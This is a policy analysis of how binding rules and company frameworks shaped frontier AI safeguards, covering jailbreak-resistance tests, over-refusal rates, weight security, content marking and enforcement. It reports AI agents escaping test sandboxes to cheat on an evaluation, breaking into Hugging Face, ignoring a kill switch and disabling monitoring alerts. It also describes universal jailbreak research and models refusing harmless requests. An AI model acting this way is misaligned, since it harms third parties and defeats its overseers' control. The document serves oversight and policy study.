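Neither the EU code nor SB 53 specifies what share of attacks a safeguard must stop, how many hours of expert attack it must withstand, or how many harmless requests it may block. There is a good argument for leaving this open. OpenAI introduced activation classifiers about a year after the drafters finished the code, and a law that prescribed the safeguards of 2025 might have discouraged the company from building these classifiers. But without such requirements, a company can choose weak safeguards without breaking a clear rule, and AISI's tests suggest that some companies do.

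### What set off the main deployments

| Date | Safeguards | Threshold in the company's framework | Relevant binding rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 | Chemical and biological weapons | None |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's "High" safeguards for biology, with ChatGPT Agent | "High" ability in biology and chemistry | None; EU duties began in August |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's "High" safeguards for hacking, with GPT-5.3-Codex | "High" ability in cybersecurity | EU duties, without fines; SB 53 |
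| September 2026 | OpenAI's strengthened safeguards for GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" ability in cybersecurity | EU duties, with fines; SB 53 |

The two deployments of 2025 came before any binding rule on safeguards for frontier models took effect. OpenAI had announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching the "High" threshold for biology and that it would strengthen its safeguards, expand its tests and add security controls. Both companies' own frameworks predated the Seoul promises and are the most direct explanation for the deployments, though the companies may also have been preparing for the EU duties, which were only months away.

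By February 2026, SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its framework, so ignoring the threshold for hacking would have carried a legal risk. But OpenAI defined the threshold itself, and it had already acted on a similar one for biology without a legal obligation. OpenAI had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the hacking threshold, but it could not rule this out because the model had passed the company's warning levels on all three of its main hacking tests. It therefore treated the model as "High" as a precaution.

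The threshold for Astra disrupted OpenAI's work more. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back its larger training runs for longer. It had a commercial interest in avoiding another such incident, but the delays are still evidence of commitment.

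Government pressure has also affected a model's release without any statute. In June 2026, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the US government. The company says it did this at the government's request. OpenAI had rated the model "High" but not "Critical" under its own framework, and it planned a general release within weeks. This is a clearer example of a government changing who could use a model than anything the EU code or the state laws have produced so far, though the public cannot read the request or judge what the government wanted to achieve.

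### How long experts take to break through

AISI's staff test safeguards by posing as attackers. They look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works across many kinds of harmful requests, and record how much expert time it takes to find one. A jailbreak counts as strong only if the forbidden answers it produces are about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

AISI published its main results in the Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of tests (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). The report compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Testers took 10 minutes to break the earlier system's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to break the later system's, about 40 times as long. They eventually broke the safeguards of every system they tested.

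This is probably the best single measurement of progress in any practice governments have asked for. AISI plausibly links the improvement to new safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of faults at several companies, and names Anthropic's classifiers as an example. Greater capability alone is unlikely to explain it. In data from a public competition, AISI found that models' scores on an advanced science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack (R² = 0.097), which fits what Ren and colleagues found in 2024.

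However, the comparison involves only two systems, and AISI does not name their developers. AISI found large differences between recent models from different companies, so part of the increase may reflect which companies it compared. AISI did both tests, and its staff may have become better at breaking safeguards over time, so the figures may understate the improvement. Most of the two years of testing took place before the EU duties began, so binding rules cannot explain much of the improvement.

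Later results concern hacking, and they do not continue the trend. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, AISI needed about 10 hours to find a universal jailbreak. Its method succeeded at least once on 77.8% of the test requests when AISI could try each up to 200 times. If every try had the same independent chance of success p, then:

1 − (1 − p)^200 = 0.778, so p ≈ 0.0075

On this assumption, each try would succeed less than 1% of the time, and an attacker would need about 133 tries on average. If they all came from one account, the company would have many chances to notice. AISI tested the model with its safety reasoner on, so account monitoring could have made a real attack harder than the 10-hour figure suggests.

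Two months later, OpenAI reported that AISI had needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. The method worked on all the harmful requests OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted on its own. The two tests differed in too many ways to conclude that the safeguards had weakened, but they show no sign of improvement. OpenAI then updated the safeguards and reported that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak its outside testers had found. AISI could not confirm that the final version worked, because OpenAI had given it a wrongly configured copy.

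The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends heavily on the attacker's skill. OpenAI hired outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks against the safety reasoner it used for GPT-5.3-Codex. They found six complete ones in 1,375 hours, or about 229 hours each, whereas AISI took about 10 hours. The targets differed somewhat, but OpenAI also observed that skilled groups succeeded faster and that less skilled groups reported no complete success. Novices would therefore probably take much longer than experts, but it is hard to estimate how much longer from expert times alone.

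OpenAI tested a universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 with and without safeguards. The company's automated search had found the jailbreak after more than 700,000 hours of computing on advanced chips. When the safeguards did not block anything, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after further repairs it solved none. The repairs worked against that attack, but attackers can look for another.

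Astra's results are better, but OpenAI chose the tests. On the company's set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures reflect the models' training alone, without the outer layers of safeguards. OpenAI also gave four private testing firms more access than ordinary users have, including information about which layer had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's automated search did find new jailbreaks that elicited help with attacks, and the company added protections against them.

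### The cost of false alarms

Evaluating a safeguard requires measuring both the share of harmful requests it stops and the share of harmless requests it blocks, because a safeguard that refused everything would stop every attack but make the model useless. OpenAI reports both for its refusal training in biology, tested without the outer layers of safeguards.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests not over-refused |
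|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the models became safer mainly by becoming more restrictive, and GPT-5.4 refused about three in ten harmless requests. By GPT-5.6 they had become more helpful but slightly less safe. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, which is consistent with real technical progress. It scored about one percentage point lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on harmless requests but was much safer. OpenAI wrote and scored these tests, and it trains its models to do well on similar requests.

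An outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a larger drawback. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio considered dangerous, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests that the safeguards let through fell from 99% to 95.3%, so they blocked almost five times as many. SecureBio's refusal figures are lower than OpenAI's safety scores, perhaps because the two organisations draw the line between acceptable and dangerous help differently. SecureBio also noted in its earlier test that the answers a model does give vary in risk.

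Classifiers can also flag many harmless answers. On a deliberately difficult set of hacking examples, the safety reasoner for GPT-5.3-Codex caught 88.8% of harmful answers (its recall), but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). OpenAI accepted the low precision because it preferred false alarms to missed attacks.

Real traffic contains far fewer harmful requests than such a test, which lowers precision:

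precision = (b × recall) ÷ (b × recall + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of conversations that are harmful and f is the share of harmless conversations that trigger an alarm. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations about hacking is harmful, and a classifier catches 89% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Then about 8% of its alarms are correct. The people who review accounts also have to check the 92% that are false, and OpenAI warns that this can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

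Tiered access is one way to reduce how much safeguards hinder legitimate work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of defensive security tasks with ordinary safeguards and 92% with those of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders. These tasks include writing a program that proves a security flaw is real, which helps a company decide which flaws to repair first. Defenders without special access therefore lose nearly all of the model's help with this work. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

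No law limits these false alarms. A developer worried about liability could set its classifiers to block more, which would hinder scientists and security staff who have no say in the setting. Losing customers to rivals gives developers some reason to block less, which probably explains part of the improvement between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

### Differences between companies, subjects and open models

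The 40-fold improvement in AISI's tests was in biology, which AISI describes as one of the best-defended subjects. AISI found that other harmful requests were often much easier to get past the safeguards, even on the same model, and that some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. The gap between subjects was smaller in OpenAI's tests of its monitors for GPT-5.6, where the full system caught 94.8% of harmful exchanges about biology and 81.6% of those about hacking.

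Part of the gap comes from differences between the subjects. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to spread a virus, while security staff ask every day how attackers break into networks. Companies' investment choices also contribute. Anthropic and OpenAI set early thresholds for biological weapons in their frameworks, and their first strong safeguards covered that subject. The frameworks may therefore have directed improvements towards the risks they named and left others less well defended.

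AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others withstood specialists for many hours. It attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which products it chooses to protect. AISI's results up to late 2025 do not show companies' scores moving closer together, as they should have if companies had converged in practice as well as on paper. The results are too early to show whether the EU code has since narrowed the gap.

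Models with downloadable weights are the hardest to defend. A user can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifier, and the developer cannot repair copies it does not control. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more promising, since the model may then never learn that material. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, but users may be able to restore the missing knowledge by training the model further.

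Even strong safeguards on the best closed models can therefore only delay misuse. AISI calls the period before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", when governments and defenders can prepare. In 2026 it estimated that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If safeguards on closed models improve while the gap shrinks, the public may gain little extra time.

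### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do the same things with them as someone who downloads an open model's weights, so the value of every safeguard on a closed model depends on how well its developer protects the weights.

The RAND report that Anthropic cited when it revised its policy grades the security of model weights by the attackers it could stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 should stop those states' top-priority operations.

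The EU code takes a similar approach but does not use levels. Each signatory must set a security goal that identifies the attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. This corresponds roughly to level 3, though signatories must also consider other attackers they can expect. The code lists measures such as encrypting stored weights, restricting access and commissioning independent security reviews, and lets signatories replace some of them with others that achieve the same aim. It exempts models less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

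Companies say little about what they have done to protect model weights, and Wang and colleagues gave them lower scores on this promise than on any other they made to the White House. OpenAI's public description of its security changed very little over several releases. Its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, mentioned the "theft of model weights used to power ChatGPT agent", a product from the previous July, which suggests that staff copied the paragraph from an earlier card. The cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 repeated the paragraph almost word for word, without the reference to ChatGPT agent. The February card said that OpenAI's security programmes "help ensure" that it finds and blocks threats quickly, while the later cards say only that they "are intended to help" do so.

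The paragraph lists sensible measures, including access control, monitoring, limits on data leaving the company's network and a programme against insider threats, but it gives no figures and does not specify which attackers the measures would stop. The Astra card was more specific, reporting that OpenAI encrypted stored versions of the model, tightened access to them and paused work that did not comply. OpenAI made these changes after the Hugging Face break-in and after finding that Astra might reach the "Critical" level, so the timing suggests that the break-in and the framework threshold prompted them more than any law did.

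No published measurement of weight security is comparable to the hours AISI reports for chatbot safeguards. AISI can test a chatbot's safeguards by using the chatbot, but testing a company's network requires permission to break in, and a detailed report could help a thief. The absence of a known theft is also weak evidence of security, because a skilled thief would try to leave no trace. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling, a gap between formal policy and actual practice, where results are hard to check.

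Strong security for model weights is also expensive. It slows down researchers who need the weights, and customers cannot see it. Companies under commercial pressure therefore have reasons to spend too little on it, which makes the case for a rule stronger here than for safeguards that protect a company's reputation. Requiring companies to describe their security cannot establish that it works. Regulators could learn more by requiring authorised break-in attempts and receiving the results in confidence. The public summary could be a single sentence, such as "An outside team with three weeks and an employee's login did not reach the weights".

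### Marking AI-generated content

Marks on AI-generated content are much easier to check. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, that states which tool made the file. Watermarking hides a signal in the content itself, for instance in tiny changes to an image's pixels. Metadata can hold more information, but it may be lost when a website processes the file. A watermark usually survives more handling but needs a matching detector.

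The EU has turned the White House promise into law and widened it. Since August 2026, providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text have had to mark the output in a machine-readable form, as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain. Users must also be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system, and deepfakes must carry a disclosure. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

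The EU rule's inclusion of text is a major change because it means nearly every company with a chatbot in Europe has output to mark, even if it generates no images or audio. The duty also applies to systems far less capable than frontier systems. Hugging Face, for example, hosts about 1.46 million demonstration applications, some of which generate content.

Text is also harder to mark than images, because there is less room to hide a signal. In one common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step, and the model slightly prefers the green ones. A detector with the key counts the green words and calculates how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

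z = (G − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of words, G is the number of green ones and γ is the share that would be green by chance. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a marked text contains 70% green words. A text of 400 words gives z = 8, which would almost never happen by chance. A text of 25 words gives z = 2, and about one unmarked text in 44 would score at least that high. A detector that flagged every text with a score of 2 or more would wrongly flag many messages that people wrote themselves. Marking can therefore work for an essay but fail for a short post, even if the company does everything the law requires.

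Content marking already had the highest score of any White House promise, and leading companies shared a technical standard before the EU duty applied. Any effect of the law should therefore be largest among smaller providers, and for text. A researcher could measure this effect using the staggered deadlines, since new systems had to comply from August and existing ones had until 2 December. The researcher would collect outputs from both groups before and after 2 December and check them for marks. If marking rose among the existing systems only as their deadline approached, the rule would be the most likely cause. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' data on Hugging Face cannot be used for this test, because they counted mentions of the act instead of marks, and the repositories they collected date from before the grace period ended.

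A high rate of marking would still measure only the procedure. The purpose is to help people recognise AI-generated content when they see it, which depends on several steps:

share recognised = share marked × share of marks that survive × share that the platform checks

If systems marked 90% of AI-generated content, 60% of the marks survived sharing and platforms checked half of the content still marked, people would learn the origin of only 27% of AI-generated content. Marking all of it would raise that share to 30%, while checking all the content still marked would raise it to 54%.

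## Audits, incident reports and enforcement

Anyone with the right detector can check whether a company marks its AI-generated images, but checking whether it tests, monitors and secures its models as it claims usually requires legal authority to demand documents, or permission to work inside its offices. In Europe, the AI Office has had the authority to demand documents since August 2026. In the United States, that authority belongs mainly to state attorneys general, who learn of problems from incident reports, whistleblowers and the press.

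### Powers and fines

| | EU AI Office | California, under SB 53 | Illinois, under SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Outside checks | Evaluators test the most advanced models, with exceptions | None required | Yearly independent audit |
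| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million a violation | $1 million at first, then $3 million |

The EU has the strongest enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is the same for every company.

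The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks the full fine.

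Blankvoort and colleagues found hardly any of these summaries in January, when the office could not yet fine anyone. In late August, more than 30 companies still had none, and the true number was probably higher because the office did not send this request to companies already in talks with it. The prospect of fines was evidently not enough to make these companies produce summaries. The office's requests provide a later starting point for measuring whether enforcement works better.

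The Commission also wants to rely less on information from providers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. As of early December, no fine or recall had been publicly reported.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves the attorney general to rely on media reports, tips and suspicion. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general write rules on some of the act's definitions. The final version instead has the state's Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's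 SB 53*. A court or a new statute may therefore have to settle disputes over the act's terms.

By the start of October 2026, California Governor Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen safeguards on AI systems and an executive order that calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

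From 2028, each large developer covered by the Illinois act must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's safety duties. The full report will go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, and the public will get a redacted summary, according to the National Law Review. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so citizens cannot sue under it.

The outside evaluators in the EU code test what a model can do, while the Illinois auditor will compare a company's conduct with its duties, including those in its own framework. A company that commits to little in its framework can pass the audit easily.

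### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that the release broke the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of SB 53.

OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires special safeguards for models with "High" hacking ability. These protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as "High", but the Midas Project said the company did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. That would violate SB 53, a state law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

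OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when "High" hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The safety report that OpenAI published with the model included this condition. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the report clarified what it had meant.

| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
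|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | "High" hacking ability | "High" hacking ability together with long-range autonomy |
| Whether the model met the condition | Yes, by OpenAI's own classification | No, on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts |
| Result | The release broke the framework | The duty did not apply |

The Midas Project also argued that even under its own interpretation, OpenAI could not be sure of its answer. An earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and used other tests as proxies.

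OpenAI applied different standards of proof to hacking and autonomy. It treated the model as "High" for hacking because it could not rule that level out, but for autonomy it relied on the model's failure to "demonstrate" the ability in proxy tests. If it had also asked whether it could rule out autonomy, it might well have had to add the safeguards. The framework may allow this difference, but using different standards weakens the claim that the duty did not apply.

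SB 53 requires developers to publicly justify material changes to their frameworks, but not clarifications. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the original text did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have admitted departing from its plan or updated the plan before the release. OpenAI maintained that it had complied with the law.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and in early December there was still no public sign of action under SB 53 over the release. Nobody has ruled on which reading is right. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks. Until a court or the legislature supplies one, a developer can gain from unclear drafting. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because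 the act sets such a low floor, requiring only that a company choose its own plan, follow it and tell the truth about it.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet connection. Agents running on the models found a previously unknown security flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face. They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on the test. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

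Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* notes that Anthropic also reported in July that Claude models had left their test environments and entered three outside organisations. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It later told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not confirmed cyber-attacks.

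In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of deliberately leaving out safeguards while it trains and tests models. Developers can have a good reason to do this, because testers learn little about dangerous abilities from a model that refuses their requests. But the test environment then has to prevent the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. A rule that requires more thorough tests of dangerous abilities can raise the risk of an accident unless the developer also improves its containment.

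OpenAI's framework was the first source of duties that might have applied. In it, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached the "Critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought that the July models appeared to qualify. Johnston agreed, but noted that another part of the definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws in this attack might not have been serious enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the level. It later gave its first "Critical" rating to GPT-6 Astra.

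The break-in also revived the February dispute. OpenAI had said that its misalignment safeguards applied only to systems with long-range autonomy, but agents had now worked for days without a person directing them. Johnston asked where the safeguards were.

California said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which probably explains the state's view. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but nobody has suggested that the break-in caused close to $1 billion in damage. The act also makes some deception of the developer reportable. Agents secretly escaping a test could arguably fit that category, but the state evidently did not think so.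 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Newsom made a mistake in choosing the narrower law.

OpenAI announced this break-in on 21 July, within about ten days, so a wider definition would have done little to speed up its disclosure. But Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

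Reporting rules also depend on developers noticing incidents. If a company's monitors catch half of all escapes and one escape in ten meets the legal definition, the state will hear of about 5%, even if the company complies fully. Lowering the threshold would raise that share to at most half. Raising it above half would require better monitoring, which SB 53 does not prescribe.

### What OpenAI asked for

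In August, OpenAI proposed an amendment on this point, asking California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier.

OpenAI's proposed wording closely matches the Hugging Face break-in. It may not cover an agent that disables the developer's own monitors, or one that uses an outside website against instructions without reaching anything confidential. Both have since become public concerns, so if legislators adopted the text as written, the law could again fit the previous incident but miss newer ones.

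Some observers saw a commercial motive in OpenAI's request. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said new duties could form a "moat" around established developers because smaller rivals would struggle more with the cost. He also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot absorb such costs. The objection is weaker if the duties apply only above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, which already excludes most small developers.

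### California sues under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the break-in and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes it as part of a wider inquiry into security incidents at the company. On 16 November Bonta filed a lawsuit, which according to Reuters is the first by a state over the cyber-attacks.

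The state makes two claims in the suit, neither under SB 53. The first is under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while missing or ignoring signs that agents had already escaped. The second claim is that unsafe testing created a public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a whole community.

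The claim about misleading statements resembles the way Davis Wright Tremaine had identified to enforce the White House promises. A company's voluntary statements about safety can therefore have legal consequences even where no AI law applies. The danger is that companies will respond by saying less about safety.

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each customer OpenAI had misled, one million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The state's other requests may matter more. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely and to give up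 profits from the alleged misconduct.

The complaint also shows how much verification depends on a company's cooperation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on these claims.

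Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing its work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would give outside reviewers more power than any American statute now does.

### How fast each kind of pressure worked

| Date | Response to the Hugging Face break-in | Days after OpenAI disclosed it |
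|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | Under 30 |
| 21 August | OpenAI calls for changes to SB 53 | 31 |
| Late August | EU AI Office sends its first requests | 34 to 39 |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing such incidents | 57 |
| End of September | California serves its subpoena | About 70 |
| 16 November | California sues | 118 |
| January 2028 | Illinois audits begin, under a law signed before the disclosure | About 530 |

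Within weeks of the accident, OpenAI paused work, moved tests into more isolated environments, tightened controls on its agents and notified affected organisations. It says the new safeguards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. No existing rule had led to changes this large so quickly.

Authorities moved fairly quickly where they already had powers. European officials used the AI Office's new powers to press OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, though the office's requests also covered other matters. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. New duties take much longer, because legislators have to agree on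 them and then give companies time to prepare.

OpenAI has no obligation to keep most of its new measures once attention fades, and the measures do not bind its competitors. They were also insufficient at first. In September the company paused training again after an agent got past several safeguards and failed to respond to a kill switch, according to Tom's Hardware. In October OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These reports may partly reflect closer inspection, so a rise in disclosed incidents does not show that control had worsened.

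The early European requests also overlapped with OpenAI's repairs, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. OpenAI had commercial and legal reasons to act at the same time. But its first pause on Astra came before the AI Office's requests and California's formal investigation, so the accident and the company's own threshold more likely caused it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an external connection before release. They could not have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's containment that way, because these were in the company's own systems. Several researchers therefore propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as its employees have, usually while working in its offices.

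*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials. METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring systems in March 2026 involved one person and covered only part of them. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

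In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis. These commitments are also voluntary. Nuclear power, banking and food production all use on-site inspection, but the law often gives public inspectors in those industries the right to enter. The comparison therefore supports a legal right of access more strongly than an invitation that the company can withdraw.

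Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and whether models remain aligned throughout development. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information before publication, but the evaluators would control the text and state whether a deletion affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the board and, if it failed to act, to a government body.

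Continuous access would shorten the time faults go unnoticed. If faults arise at random and audits always catch them, a yearly audit finds a fault after six months on average, and a quarterly one after about six weeks. Frontier developers may release several models in six months. An evaluator who works on site every day might notice a fault sooner and could also check whether a repair holds.

The main difficulty is keeping evaluators independent. A developer that chooses its evaluators, pays them or decides what they may see can favour those who are easy to work with. The Illinois law does not remove this problem, since each developer hires its own auditor. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers and evaluators agree on access and independence in advance, and that developers be required to explain any refusal to provide information. These terms help, but a developer can still decline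 to invite a demanding evaluator back. A regulator could reduce the pressure on evaluators to be lenient by assigning them to developers and collecting the fees itself.

Confidentiality is a more manageable problem. On-site evaluators see more trade secrets than remote ones, sometimes by accident, but the developer can control what leaves the building, so on-site work can be safer than sending sensitive material out. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, vetting, limits on what evaluators can take away and a waiting period before they join a competitor. Developers may also fear that evaluators will find something that leads to a lawsuit, and California's suit will have strengthened that fear. Charnock and colleagues also propose agreed procedures for publication and for cases where the law compels disclosure, but a contract cannot protect a company from every subpoena.

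The shortage of qualified people will be harder to solve. One person needed three weeks to examine part of one company's monitoring. If proper coverage took six specialists at each of eight developers, it would require 48 people who understand frontier models well enough to find what the company's own staff missed and who haven't been hired away by a developer. The Illinois mandate could attract people to the profession, but if demand for audits rises before enough of them join, developers may get audits that mostly confirm that the right documents exist.

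Other proposals would have the federal government act directly. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and developers would have to preserve forensic records of incidents. These records would help evaluators regardless of the bill's other effects, since the team at OpenAI lacked direct access to much of the evidence.

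### Carnegie's assessment of SB 53

The fullest assessment of California's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think-tank, published on 10 November 2026, six days before the state sued. The paper describes a division of labour in which SB 53 relies on developers, who hold most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies then verify developers' claims about risks and about how well their practices work.

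They defend this on the grounds that legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while serious harm may occur if they wait for proof. A law that produces evidence can improve later laws. On this view, SB 53 should be judged partly by how much the state learns from it, even if company practice changes little at first.

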